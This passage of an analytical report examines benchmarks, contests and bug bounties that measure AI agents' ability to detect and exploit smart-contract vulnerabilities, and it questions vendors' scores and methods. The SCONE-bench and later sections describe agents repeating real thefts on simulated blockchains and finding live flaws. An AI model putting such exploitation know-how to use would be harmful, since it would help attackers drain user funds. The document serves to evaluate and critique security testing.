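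OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge agents. But it explains why each attack would fail, and anyone can check those explanations against the code.

### What models may remember

OpenZeppelin checked the newest audits because models were least likely to have seen them in training. It gives May 2025 as the training cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, and most of EVMbench's contests took place in 2024 and 2025. Blocking internet access during the test stops an agent from looking up the contest reports, but not from recalling any it saw in training.

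EVMbench's makers added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI companies find the benchmark's files and exclude them from training data. The string doesn't help companies exclude the original contest reports, which were already online without it.

Nobody has shown how much this inflates the scores. Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of memorization. In their test on 22 later thefts, which no model could have seen in training, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 65% of the bugs. That test differs too much from EVMbench to compare the scores, but the result makes it unlikely that the model's EVMbench score came mostly from memory.

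### Scores from companies that sell agents

Within weeks of the launch, companies with purpose-built agents were publishing much higher detection scores than the general coding tools had. Dria says Kai found 64.2% of the bugs. In April 2026 Nethermind reported 67% for AuditAgent. In June 2026 Cecuro, which makes another purpose-built agent, claimed 91.45%, consistent with finding 107 of 117 bugs.

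| Agent | Who ran the test | Detection score | Approximate bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI and Paradigm | 45.6% | 55 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Peng and colleagues | 47.5% | 57 of 120 |
| Kai | Dria | 64.2% | 77 of 120 |
| AuditAgent | Nethermind | 67% | 80 of 120 |
| Cecuro's agent | Cecuro | 91.45% | 107 of 117 |

A good scaffold plausibly raises the score. Kai found about 41% more bugs than Claude Opus 4.6 did at launch, and AuditAgent found about 43% more than the same model, based on the 47% score Nethermind gives for it. In Dedaub's second run, the best purpose-built agent beat a plain model by a similar margin, 33%.

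But a company can raise its score on EVMbench without making its agent better at finding new bugs, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The tasks and answers have been public since February 2026. A developer can run an agent, see which bugs it missed, adjust its instructions and try again. After several rounds, the agent may do well on these 40 codebases but be no better on new ones. Many security tools also draw on records of past vulnerabilities, and a collection of old contest reports could easily contain the answers.

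EVMbench does little to discourage false reports, as Nethermind's results show. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the company's tool first flagged 3,230 possible bugs and then filtered them down to 798, which lowered its detection score from 74% to 67%. A developer would probably prefer the filtered reports, which average about 20 findings instead of 81, but EVMbench gives no credit for the shorter reports. Nethermind published the lower score, but a company that wanted first place would do better to switch the filter off.

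Even after filtering, the 798 findings covered only about 80 of the bugs on the key. The other findings aren't necessarily mistakes, because the key lists only selected high-severity bugs and the tool may have found real bugs that aren't on it.

Dria's explanation of Kai's high score is doubtful. It credits a step in which a second agent checks every suspected bug and discards those that aren't real. Discarding reports may make Kai much more useful, but it can't raise recall, so something else in the system must account for the score, such as its repeated searches for different types of bug.

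Companies also choose whether to publish their scores. A company whose agent scored 40% would have little reason to announce it, so the published scores probably come from the agents that did best on this test.

The few results on other code are much lower. AuditAgent found 67% of the bugs on EVMbench, but in 2025 an earlier version found only 43% of the high-severity bugs reported in Nethermind's own audits. Some of that difference could be due to improvements in the agent. In Dedaub's first run, which took place the same month as Cecuro's claim, the best purpose-built agent found 40% of the serious Solidity bugs. The comparison is loose because Dedaub didn't test Cecuro's agent and included medium-severity bugs. Still, the 51-point gap is a good reason to doubt that Cecuro's agent finds nine in ten serious bugs until an outsider tests it on unpublished code.

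### Scores for newer models

The March results are already old. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, from September 2026, appears to be the most recent independent study to use EVMbench. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.1 with and without packaged audit instructions, mainly to find out whether the instructions help. It also measured precision, which the original benchmark does not measure.

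No one seems to have published EVMbench scores for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in Dedaub's test. They would probably do much better than the models of early 2026. In Dedaub's audits, the share of Solidity bugs that a plain model found almost doubled between June and the second run about four months later. The 47.5% score is therefore probably below what agents can do now.

*CyberChainBench* (2026), a related benchmark that tests agents on real vulnerabilities from live blockchains, suggests that models available in mid-2026 still had much room for improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% for detection, which requires identifying the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, and 43.7% for exploitation. Claude improved from 30.9% for detection and 37.4% for exploitation with Opus 4.6 to 33.8% and 42.3% with Opus 4.7. These scores aren't comparable with EVMbench's because the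 bugs and the scoring are different.

New EVMbench scores will also be harder to interpret. A model trained in late 2026 may have seen every contest report on the list, the benchmark's own files and months of online discussion about them. A score of 90% from such a model would be weaker evidence of skill than the same score in February.

### What the scores say about people

People on both sides have used EVMbench to predict what will happen to human auditors. Yukseloglu expects agents to take over a growing share of the work. Zhou wrote on X that agents are not close to replacing humans, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* (2026). Paradigm invests in cryptocurrency projects and BlockSec sells security services, so neither is neutral.

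The benchmark can't show whether agents outperform human researchers, because its answer key consists of bugs that people found in the contests and it has no separate human score. An agent that scores 47.5% has found fewer of these bugs than all the contestants combined, but it may have done better or worse than any given contestant.

Contest records could fill this gap. If 30 of 100 contestants report a bug, the average contestant's recall on that bug is 30%. Averaging this share over every bug in the answer key would give the average contestant's overall recall, and the same records would give the recall of the best individuals.

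In the contest that Zellic's agent V12 entered, 69 of the 323 researchers (21%) reported the same high-severity bug as V12. If that bug were typical of those in EVMbench, the average contestant would have found 21% of the benchmark's bugs, less than half of the 47.5% that Claude Opus 4.6 found. One bug is far too little evidence to establish this, but the average contestant would match Claude Opus 4.6 only if nearly half of all entrants reported the typical high-severity bug.

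The average contestant is a weak baseline, though. Some contestants may spend only a few hours on the code, and many look for one or two valuable bugs instead of trying to find them all. A developer would learn more from comparing agents with the few people who regularly win the largest prizes, on code that neither group has seen.

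## Real thefts repeated in simulation

Contest participants reported most of EVMbench's bugs before anyone could use them to steal money, but several teams have tested agents on bugs that thieves found first. They copy the blockchain as it stood just before a real theft and ask an agent to repeat the theft on the copy. The agent succeeds if it ends up with more money, so no AI judge has to decide whether a report describes the right flaw.

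### How SCONE-bench works

The main test of this kind is SCONE-bench, short for Smart Contracts Exploitation benchmark. Xiao and colleagues built it in a fellowship project run by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, and published it in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, Binance Smart Chain and Base. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that reproduce past attacks.

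Many cryptocurrency thefts don't involve a flaw in a contract. The thief may instead trick an employee or steal the private key that controls an account. To exclude these thefts, the researchers had three language models judge whether an agent could have carried out each one, and settled disagreements by hand. The same models then identified the flawed contract in each remaining case.

For each theft, the agent gets the contract's source code, its balances and details of where its tokens trade. It has 60 minutes to write a program that profits from a flaw. It starts with 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's own currency. The attempt succeeds if the agent's balance grows by at least 0.1 units, a minimum meant to exclude tiny gains from ordinary trading.

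Xiao and colleagues also add up the money stolen in simulation, converted to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. They prefer this total to a count of successes because attackers care about money. In the case of a token called FPC, for example, a count would treat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as equal, although GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many more places with the same weakness.

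The dollar total, however, mostly measures how much money the contracts held. Among 48 contracts robbed after the start of 2025, the researchers found almost no correlation between code complexity and the size of the loss, so an agent that takes more money hasn't necessarily solved a harder problem.

### What the agents managed to steal

Ten models each had eight tries at every contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 (51%), taking $550.1 million in simulated money. This result pools up to 80 attempts per contract, so it is weak evidence of what one agent would do in one attempt. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 387 robbed contracts in an environment derived from SCONE-bench. The agents correctly named the cause of the theft only 23.5% of the time.

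Nearly all of the $550.1 million came from older thefts, which may have appeared in the models' training data. Of 34 contracts robbed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, worth up to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues used a cutoff of June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best individual result, exploiting 13 of 20 contracts (65%) for $3.7 million.

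Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, made up 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 averaged about $22,000. FPC accounted for about 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's total, and the model's other 12 successes brought in only about $200,000. Its success in repeating 13 of 20 thefts is better evidence of skill than the money is, although with so few thefts its true success rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%.

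The models did slightly better on the new thefts (56%) than on the whole set (51%), which suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for their success. By contrast, *CyberChainBench*, which uses 541 thefts from the same public collection, found that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on newer thefts. Its exploitation score fell from 44.9% on thefts before 2025 to 38.8% on later ones, and its detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%.

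Memorization could explain why detection fell more. To score on detection, an agent only has to name the faulty function and the type of flaw, both of which it could have memorized from a news article. A working exploit is harder to memorize. Another possible explanation is that the newer thefts are harder. The comparison also assumes that all thefts from 2025 onwards happened after every model's training cutoff, which is doubtful for models released in 2026. If some of the "new" thefts were in the training data too, the comparison understates the effect of memorization.

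### A scan of contracts with no known flaws

Xiao and colleagues scanned 2,849 recent contracts for unreported flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025, of which 73,542 were tokens of a standard type. They kept only the recently traded tokens that had published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every contract once and found two new flaws, apparently the same two. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's rewards could also change the contract's records. The other contract did not check who was entitled to collect certain fees. In both cases, the developer made the simple mistake of leaving out a restriction.

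The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476 and earned $3,694 in simulated revenue, leaving only $218 before paying anyone to build or run the system. Each run cost $1.22 on average, but each vulnerable contract cost $1,738 to find because nearly all the runs found nothing.

An earlier scan could have been much more profitable. The flaw in the reward function was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the market for the token held more money. Costs were also falling, as the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models.

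Other people found both flaws at about the same time as the agents. The researchers got no reply from the developers of the first contract. While they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group that responds to cryptocurrency attacks, an anonymous volunteer independently recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract, and four days after the agents discovered its flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

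Nobody knows whether the volunteer or the attacker used AI, so the scan doesn't show that agents find flaws people would miss. Even a four-day lead is useful, though, because a thief could take the money first, or a defender could warn the developer, if the developer can be found.

There is also some evidence of agents finding flaws in more valuable contracts. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a purpose-built agent called Heimdallr, which found four confirmed new flaws in live projects that held about $400 million. Some of the researchers work at Amber Group, a cryptocurrency firm. Finding four flaws in projects of that size is more impressive than finding two in small tokens, but it doesn't show how many flaws Heimdallr missed in the same code.

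### Twelve newer thefts

Anthropic repeated the benchmark in May 2026 with newer models and 12 newer thefts (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). The thefts were all reported after 1 January 2026, later than the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. All the models were Anthropic's own, and each again had eight tries per contract.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, succeeded on all 12 thefts. It took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next-best model. A model with Claude Opus 4.5's earlier success rate of 65% would succeed on all 12 less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is very likely real, unless the new thefts happened to be easier. Mythos Preview might still fail on other thefts, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20.

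As before, much of the money probably came from one contract. One of the 12 thefts was from Truebit, a company that handles costly computations for other digital assets. The real thief took $26.44 million in January 2026, according to The Record. If Claude Mythos Preview took about as much from the copy, Truebit accounts for three-quarters of the $35 million. Only one other model, Claude Opus 4.7, could exploit Truebit.

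Halborn, a security firm, says the Truebit contract was five years old and its source code was not public. The flaw was an arithmetic error in how the contract priced its tokens. Thieves had evidently missed it for five years, but Claude Mythos Preview found it within eight tries once somebody had pointed the model at the right contract.

Xiao and colleagues had estimated that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months as new models came out. In the update, Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for models since Claude Opus 4.5. They give the earlier estimate as 1.1 months, but the figure in the original post is 1.3.

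Neither figure is a good basis for a forecast. Doubling every 0.7 months would multiply revenue by about 145,000 in a year, but the 12 contracts hold a fixed amount of money and Claude Mythos Preview has already exploited all of them. One contract can also supply most of the total, so a trend in dollars can depend heavily on it. The share of contracts exploited, which rose from 13 of 20 to 12 of 12, is a more reliable measure of progress.

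### Why BlockSec's agents stole nothing

Peng and colleagues, whose team includes BlockSec's co-founder, got a very different result in March 2026. The 22 thefts they studied all took place after mid-February 2026. Each contract had one high-severity flaw, and its code was either public or recoverable.

In the detection test, Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of 20 flaws and GPT-5.3-Codex found 13 of 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which came second on EVMbench, found only 6 of 20. Some totals are below 22 because a few runs timed out or their grading failed.

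In the exploitation test, five agents attempted all 22 thefts. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. By coincidence, Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 13 out of 20 on SCONE-bench, but it had to steal the money, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 only had to describe the flaw. The conditions of the two exploitation tests differed in several ways:

| | SCONE-bench, December 2025 | BlockSec's incidents, March 2026 |
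|---|---|---|
| Strongest Claude model | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Thefts | 20, after 1 June 2025 | 22, after mid-February 2026 |
| Tries per theft | 8 | 1 |
| Time limit | 60 minutes | 6 hours |
| Information | Code, balances and trading details supplied | Agent had to look up the state of the blockchain |
| Starting money | 1,000,000 units of currency | Agent had to obtain the tokens it needed |
| Success rule | Gain of at least 0.1 units | Any net profit |
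| Result | 13 of 20 | 0 of 22 |

The models and the time limit can't explain the gap, because BlockSec's agents had a newer Claude model and six times as long. The success rules can't explain it either, because 0.1 Ether was worth about $310 at January 2026 prices, which made SCONE-bench's minimum slightly stricter than BlockSec's.

The number of tries explains only part of the difference. To succeed on 65% of contracts within eight tries, Claude Opus 4.5 must have averaged at least a 12% chance of success per try. At that rate, 110 single tries would produce about 13 thefts, and the chance of none would be less than one in a million. Some of BlockSec's other agents may have been weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, but at the same 12% rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would fail all 22 of its tries only about 6% of the time.

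The agents in *CyberChainBench* had more help, because they were told the type of flaw and the faulty function and could test their attempts repeatedly for 30 minutes. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.4%, measured as the share of the real thief's profit it obtained. If it could recognize 65% of BlockSec's flaws unaided and exploit 37% of those, it would have succeeded on about five of the 22, so the missing hints don't fully explain the zero successes on BlockSec's flaws.

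The starting conditions probably mattered more. Peng and colleagues found that agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up data without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others couldn't put together the sequence of loans and other steps needed for a profitable attack. SCONE-bench supplied much of that data at the start. It also gave each agent funds worth about $3.1 billion on Ethereum at January 2026 prices, so an agent would rarely have needed a loan.

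A fault in the test environment could also explain why the agents failed even on the incidents whose flaws nearly all of them had recognized. The intermediary service that may have lowered the team's EVMbench scores could have affected this test too. But the team's agents still scored up to 61.1% on EVMbench's exploit mode, so they were able to exploit some contracts.

The result of an April 2026 test falls between these two. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested GPT-5.4 on 20 past thefts from Ethereum contracts. In all of them, the thief had distorted a price that the contract relied on. The agent was told to look for this type of flaw, and it identified the flaw every time, even when it couldn't profit from it.

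The agent initially made a profit in 10 of the 20 cases, but it had access to blockchain data from after the thefts, which revealed answers. When the researchers cut off that access, it made a profit in only 2. It succeeded in 14 when they gave it guidance drawn from the same 20 thefts. Park and Gleason work at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency.

The profit required for success affected how long the agent kept trying. Park and Gleason originally set it at $10,000. The agent often estimated that it couldn't make that much and gave up, even where the real thief had taken more than $1 million. When they lowered the requirement to $100, the agent kept trying for longer and succeeded more often. An agent can therefore score low because it estimates profit badly as well as because it can't carry out the theft.

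BlockSec's result of zero probably understates what a determined attacker could have done with the same models, because a real attacker can practise on a private copy of the blockchain as many times as the budget allows. The result is also out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview came out after the test. It has little bearing on whether agents could replace auditors. The 65% detection score is more relevant to that question, because auditors need to find flaws but don't need to steal anything.

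### Results for purpose-built agents

The highest detection score on real thefts comes from a company that sells the agent it tested. Cecuro's *Specialized AI Detects 92% of Real-World DeFi Exploits Worth $97M* (2026) describes a test on 90 contracts that thieves robbed between October 2024 and early 2026. Cecuro's agent found the flaw in 92% of them, while a general coding agent using the same model, GPT-5.1, found it in 34%.

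The contracts in which Cecuro's agent found the flaw accounted for a much smaller share of the money, $96.8 million of the $228 million lost in the 90 thefts, or 42%. If the company calculated both sums in the same way, the seven or so contracts that its agent missed accounted for more than half of the losses. The contracts in which the plain agent found the flaw accounted for only $7.5 million, about 3%.

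Cecuro's agent found about 2.7 times as many flaws as the plain one, a far bigger advantage than in Dedaub's second run, where the best purpose-built agent found a third more bugs than a plain model. The plain agent in Cecuro's test may have been an unusually weak baseline. According to Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities*, it sometimes spent most of its budget on a minor contract and never reached the faulty function. It also tended to stop after a few findings. Newer models may need less help with both problems.

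Cecuro published the 90 cases and the plain agent but withheld its own agent to prevent misuse, so outsiders can check the 34% but not the 92%. All 90 contracts had a serious flaw, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound contract.

Heimdallr achieved a similar rate on a smaller set. Hu and colleagues report that it reconstructed 17 of 20 high-value attacks that occurred after June 2025, which caused $384 million in losses. Its developers ran this test themselves, as Cecuro did. But the size of the losses is some evidence that purpose-built agents can recognize the flaws behind large thefts, not only those in small tokens.

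### Could agents have carried out half of 2025's thefts?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits autonomously. They base this on the 19 successes in 34 thefts, but that result does not support so strong a claim.

With a sample of only 34 thefts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 71%, even if the sample is representative. The 19 successes also combine the results of three models with eight tries each. None of the 34 thefts took place in January or February, because the cutoff for most of the models was March.

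The sample also leaves out stolen keys and trickery, which caused some of the largest losses of 2025. Thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency that year, according to figures in The Record, including $1.5 billion in one break-in at the exchange Bybit. The agents' $4.6 million equals about 0.1% of the year's total.

The agents also failed to repeat some of the year's big contract thefts. SCONE-bench's data include a $9.6 million theft from the Resupply project in June 2025, more than twice what the agents took from all 34 contracts. Their total also excludes the much larger Balancer theft in November, either because the benchmark didn't include it or because the agents failed to repeat it. It would be more accurate to claim that agents could have repeated roughly half of the thefts that relied on a flaw in a contract's code, mostly small ones, if someone had told them where to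 look.

Being told which contract to attack helped the agents a great deal. The real thieves had to find a vulnerable contract among millions, most of which were worthless, secure or both. In SCONE-bench, the researchers had already picked the contract and copied the blockchain from a time when the contract held enough money to be worth robbing. Any test built from past thefts has this selection problem, because it uses only contracts that thieves have already found.

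In *CyberChainBench*, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 known victims at a computing cost of $2.39 each, or about $120,000 for every dollar spent. In the scan of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 took $1.06 for every dollar. Testing only known victims must explain much of the difference, since nearly all the money in the scan was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. It doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 is a newer model and the scan covered only small, recent tokens.

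Attackers can overcome some of this by searching more widely. At $1.22 per run, examining the 23,500 traded tokens with published code would cost about $29,000, but examining all 9.4 million contracts on the original list would cost about $11.5 million. Attackers would therefore need cheap filters to choose which contracts to examine, and a filter can exclude the best target. The researchers' filters would have excluded Truebit, whose contract was too old and had no published source code.

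The selection problem also distorts the comparison with people. The thieves have a 100% success rate on these contracts because a contract is listed only if somebody stole from it. Nobody counted the contracts they examined without finding anything, or the flaws they overlooked.

Tests on past thefts make auditors look worse than they are, because the tests leave out every contract in which auditors found the dangerous bug and the developers fixed it before launch. Several of the contracts in Cecuro's test had passed professional audits, and the auditors had missed the flaw in each of those. An agent that detects even one of those flaws appears to outperform the auditors. Tests that use an audit report as the answer key make auditors look better than they are.

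## Agents and people competing for money in contests and bug bounties

Live contests and bounty programmes test people and agents on code whose bugs nobody has listed yet, so an agent is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But prize money is an imperfect measure of skill, because it also depends on how early a report arrives and how many others report the same bug.

### How a contest turns bugs into prize money

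One of the largest recent contests covered Fusaka, an upgrade to Ethereum that took effect in December 2025. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025), the contest ran for four weeks from 15 September on the contest platform Sherlock. Entrants examined clients, the programs that run the Ethereum network, rather than smart contracts. A valid report earned double points in the first week and 1.5 times the normal points in the second.

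Sherlock's *The Ethereum Fusaka Audit Contest* required every report to include a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the bug. Problems the developers had already noted publicly didn't count. Under the Ethereum Foundation's rules, its security team had the final word on all judging and could raise a bug's severity.

Contests also usually split the reward for a bug among everyone who reports it. Suppose a contest has ten bugs and offers $10,000 for each. An agent reports nine easy ones, but 49 other entrants report the same nine, so the agent gets $200 for each and $1,800 in total. A person reports only the tenth bug, which nobody else noticed, and gets $10,000. The person places far above the agent despite finding far fewer bugs.

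Splitting the reward among everyone who reports the same bug makes sense for the project, which gains nothing from a fiftieth report. An entrant's rank therefore roughly reflects how much they added to what the others found, but it is a poor measure of recall, the share of all the bugs that they found.

The bonus for early reports favours agents, which can finish a review in hours. Suppose each bug is worth one point before the bonus and is reported by only one entrant. Under the Fusaka rules, an entrant who reports four bugs in the first week earns 8 points and beats someone who reports seven in the third week. A slower but more thorough person could therefore place below an agent that found fewer bugs.

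### How AI entrants have placed

Savant Chat, an AI auditing service, announced in September 2025 that it had come sixth in a Sherlock contest. A single placing is weak evidence, because a company can easily enter an agent in many contests and announce only its best result. If 100 equally good entrants compete, each has a 6% chance of finishing in the top six, and a 52% chance of doing so at least once in 12 such contests. Readers also can't tell from the placing how many of the bugs Savant Chat found.

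Luck is a less plausible explanation for fourth place in the Fusaka contest, which had more than 510 participants by Sherlock's count, but an agent and a person earned that place together. DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software* describes how the security firm Octane partnered with a pseudonymous researcher called Guhu, who reviewed the potential bugs that Octane's AI flagged. They submitted 17 issues, of which the developers fixed 16, and won $70,633.

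The contest produced 99 findings in total, so the 17 reports from the team that came fourth could cover at most 17% of them. Most of the findings were minor, though. Sherlock lists 4 as high severity, 2 as medium, 8 as low and 85 as informational.

Octane says nine of its issues were severe, but Sherlock lists only six findings of medium severity or above, so Octane was probably using a looser definition. Octane also believes it was the only entrant to report six of the nine. If so, that is more impressive than fourth place, because Ethereum's developers would not have learned of those six from anyone else in the contest.

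The result doesn't show what Octane's AI could have done alone. Guhu may have rejected many false reports, or may have done little more than confirm good ones. Clients are also a different kind of software from smart contracts, so finding bugs in clients doesn't guarantee success with smart contracts.

GatlingX entered its agent, Hackbot, in seven public smart contract contests over two months. Hackbot reported 11 bugs, and the developers confirmed seven of them, including two of high severity that earned rewards. The company puts the average at one to two bugs per contest, but that includes unconfirmed reports, and the average is one when only confirmed bugs are counted.

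Even a serious bug can earn little in a contest if many people report it. Zellic's agent V12 found a high-severity contest bug that 69 researchers reported. A $10,000 reward split equally among them would pay each about $145. Zellic says V12 had made 39 findings by its launch, but that total combines contests with the firm's own audits and other code, so it doesn't show how the agent performed against other contestants.

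Agents look much stronger on contests that have already ended. The Ackee agent that Gattermayer and colleagues describe found 63 of 94 high-severity bugs from old contests. It found all 6 in a contest for Virtuals but only 4 of 11 in one for Notional Exponent. With that much variation, an agent could place well in one contest and badly in the next without any change in its ability. Virtuals also appears in GatlingX's list of contests, but the two companies' counts aren't comparable because GatlingX's agent worked on a live contest, while Ackee's worked on bugs that people had already reported.

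A general coding agent did much worse in a test on live contests. Cecuro (2026) ran five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code without special tools or prompts, on three contests at Sherlock and Code4rena. By the company's count, none of their 93 findings was valid. The same model had found 47.5% of the bugs on EVMbench. If the three contests had contained only five comparable bugs in total, a single agent with that success rate would have had a 4% chance of missing them all.

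Possible explanations are that the live contests had few serious bugs, or harder ones, and that the model remembered some of EVMbench's answers. Cecuro also sells a purpose-built agent, so it benefits when general agents do badly. The result dates from March 2026, and Dedaub's audits suggest that plain models improved a lot later that year, so the result is a poor guide to what a general agent could earn now.

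Contest leaderboards don't show how much human help an agent had, because they rank accounts. An account may belong to a person working unaided, a person using several agents, or a company that submits whatever its agent produces. Outsiders know about Savant Chat, GatlingX and Octane because the companies chose to announce their results. No contest platform seems to have published a separate ranking of autonomous agents for 2026, so the record leaves out agents that did badly and agents whose good results weren't announced.

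### Competing with the whole crowd

A project that pays for a contest gets the combined findings of everyone who enters. In November 2026 a contest for a project called Plether drew 310 researchers, who found 18 distinct critical bugs. An agent might have needed to find only a few of these to beat any one researcher, but it would have had to find all 18 to match the whole group.

A group of researchers can find far more bugs than its average member. Suppose a contract has 18 bugs, and each of 310 researchers has a 1% chance of finding any given bug, independently of the others. The researchers would find an average of 0.18 bugs each, and about 83% of them would find none. But the chance that all 310 miss a particular bug is 0.99^310, or about 4%, so together they would find about 17 of the 18.

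If an agent with a 45% chance of finding each bug joined the contest, it would find about 8 on average, 45 times as many as the average researcher. But the crowd would find most of those 8 without it. The crowd misses 0.8 bugs on average, and the agent would find 45% of those. It could therefore win the contest easily while adding only about a third of a bug to the total found.

The agent would be more useful if some of the bugs were much harder to find. If each researcher had only a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing a bug, all 310 would miss it 73% of the time. An agent with a good chance of finding that bug would add to what even a large crowd usually finds. The six unique issues that Octane reports would be examples, if other entrants did miss them.

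Raw totals from different contests are hard to compare. The more than 510 entrants in the Fusaka contest found no critical bugs, but Ethereum's developers had already reviewed the code extensively, and the definition of a critical bug was unusually demanding. A flaw would qualify, for example, if it let an attacker "slash" more than half of Ethereum's validators, taking away part of the deposits that these network operators put down. A bug that could empty a smart contract might fall far short of that standard.

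The crowd is also no longer a purely human baseline. Many of the Plether researchers were probably using AI by late 2026, though nobody has measured how many. If an agent had lost to them, it might have lost partly to other agents supervised by people.

Older contests would give a cleaner human baseline, because the entrants had weaker AI tools or none. But current models may have been trained on the reports from those contests. To compare unaided people with agents on code that is new to the models, researchers would have to run a new contest in which some entrants agreed not to use AI, and find a way to enforce the agreement.

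### More people are finding critical bugs in deployed contracts

Bug bounties reward speed even more than contests do. Under one programme's terms on the bounty platform HackenProof, only the first person to report a flaw can be paid, and researchers must report a flaw within 24 hours of finding it. If an agent reports a bug on Monday and a person finds the same bug on Tuesday, the agent earns the whole bounty, so winning a bounty doesn't show that people would have missed the bug.

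Immunefi, another bounty platform, has the best figures on how many people find serious flaws in this way. From January to November 2026 it counted 207 researchers who found at least one confirmed critical bug, up from 107 a year earlier. Payments rose from $6.1 million to $13.7 million.

The number of successful researchers almost doubled, far too large a change to be chance. The money grew mostly because more people were earning it. If all of it went to the researchers in the count, the average rose only 16%, from about $57,000 to $66,000. This would make sense if AI were helping people who previously couldn't find a critical bug more than it was raising the earnings of those who already could.

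Immunefi's security chief believes that nearly all of these researchers use AI but can't measure this. AI probably helps them. Giovanni Vignone, Octane's founder, told DL News that AI lets researchers form theories about bugs, check them and write reports ten times faster. Octane sells a tool for this, so he may be exaggerating, but even a much smaller gain would let one researcher examine more contracts.

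The increase could also have other causes. More projects may have offered bounties, or offered larger ones, and more people may have joined the platform. There may have been more bugs to find, because developers increasingly use AI to write code. In February 2026, a bug in AI-generated code cost users of Moonwell, a lending application, nearly $2.7 million. One of Moonwell's engineers said the code had passed an audit by Halborn.

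Even if AI caused the entire increase, Immunefi's figures wouldn't show that agents outperform people. Immunefi lists each bug under a person's name, whether that researcher asked a model to explain one function or left an agent running for a week. The figures suggest that people with AI now find more critical bugs than people did a year ago, when fewer of them had good tools.

To test whether agents do better alone, Immunefi would need to know who chose the target, who first suspected the flaw and who proved it was real. It would also need to compare the agents with people who work without AI, but if nearly every successful researcher uses AI, the platform has hardly any such people left.

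### Large bounties credited to agents

Some bounty reports do credit an agent with finding the bug. These are the best-known cases, with the dates their promoters give:

| Credited finder | Bounty | Date | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built by Gabriel Balko and Harel Rom | $250,000 | By January 2026 | Event announcement |
| Anatomist Security's agent | $400,000 | Early 2026 | Pseudonymous blog post |
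| Octane's AI, with Guhu | $50,000 | By February 2026 | Company statement |
| Agent on HackenProof | $250,000 | April 2026 | Pseudonymous blog post |
| Grego AI's agent | $250,000 | By May 2026 | Company statement |

The largest bounty has the weakest evidence behind it. It concerns Solana, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum. In the main account, *When AI Finds What Humans Miss*, a blogger called ohmygod writes that Anatomist's agent autonomously discovered a critical flaw in Solana's validator software. The software didn't properly check memory addresses after updating them, so a program could have reached data outside its permitted area. The flawed feature was never active on Solana's main network.

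According to the post, the agent worked out what the new code was supposed to guarantee, compared it with the older version and tried to build a proof of concept. The post describes the agent as a byproduct of making better tools for human researchers. Neither Anatomist nor the Solana Foundation, which reportedly paid the bounty, seems to have published how much the agent did without help.

The dates are another reason to doubt the story. The programme of CYBERSEC (2025), a security conference, lists a talk for 17 April 2025 on what appears to be the same flaw. The listing describes a bug in Solana's validator that came from the same optimization in version 1.16 and had the same consequences, and it doesn't mention AI. If so, somebody knew about the flaw well before early 2026, when the blogger says the agent discovered it. An agent might have found it before the talk and been credited later.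 The post's dates are unreliable in any case, since it also puts the Truebit theft in March 2026, two months too late.

PANTHERA reports in *How AI Agents Are Finding Smart Contract Vulnerabilities That Humans Miss* that the platform HackenProof awarded $250,000 in April 2026 for a bug that an AI agent found without human guidance. HackenProof doesn't seem to have confirmed this publicly. PANTHERA runs an agent that looks for open contests and bounties, scans the code and submits reports, so it is not a neutral source.

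PANTHERA may have been describing Grego AI's bounty, since the amount is the same and the dates are close. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Grego AI debuts, claims record $250,000 bounty* (2026), the company says its system found a flaw that could have let an attacker take $27.7 million from a major blockchain protocol. Grego AI did not name the protocol, so the claim is hard to check.

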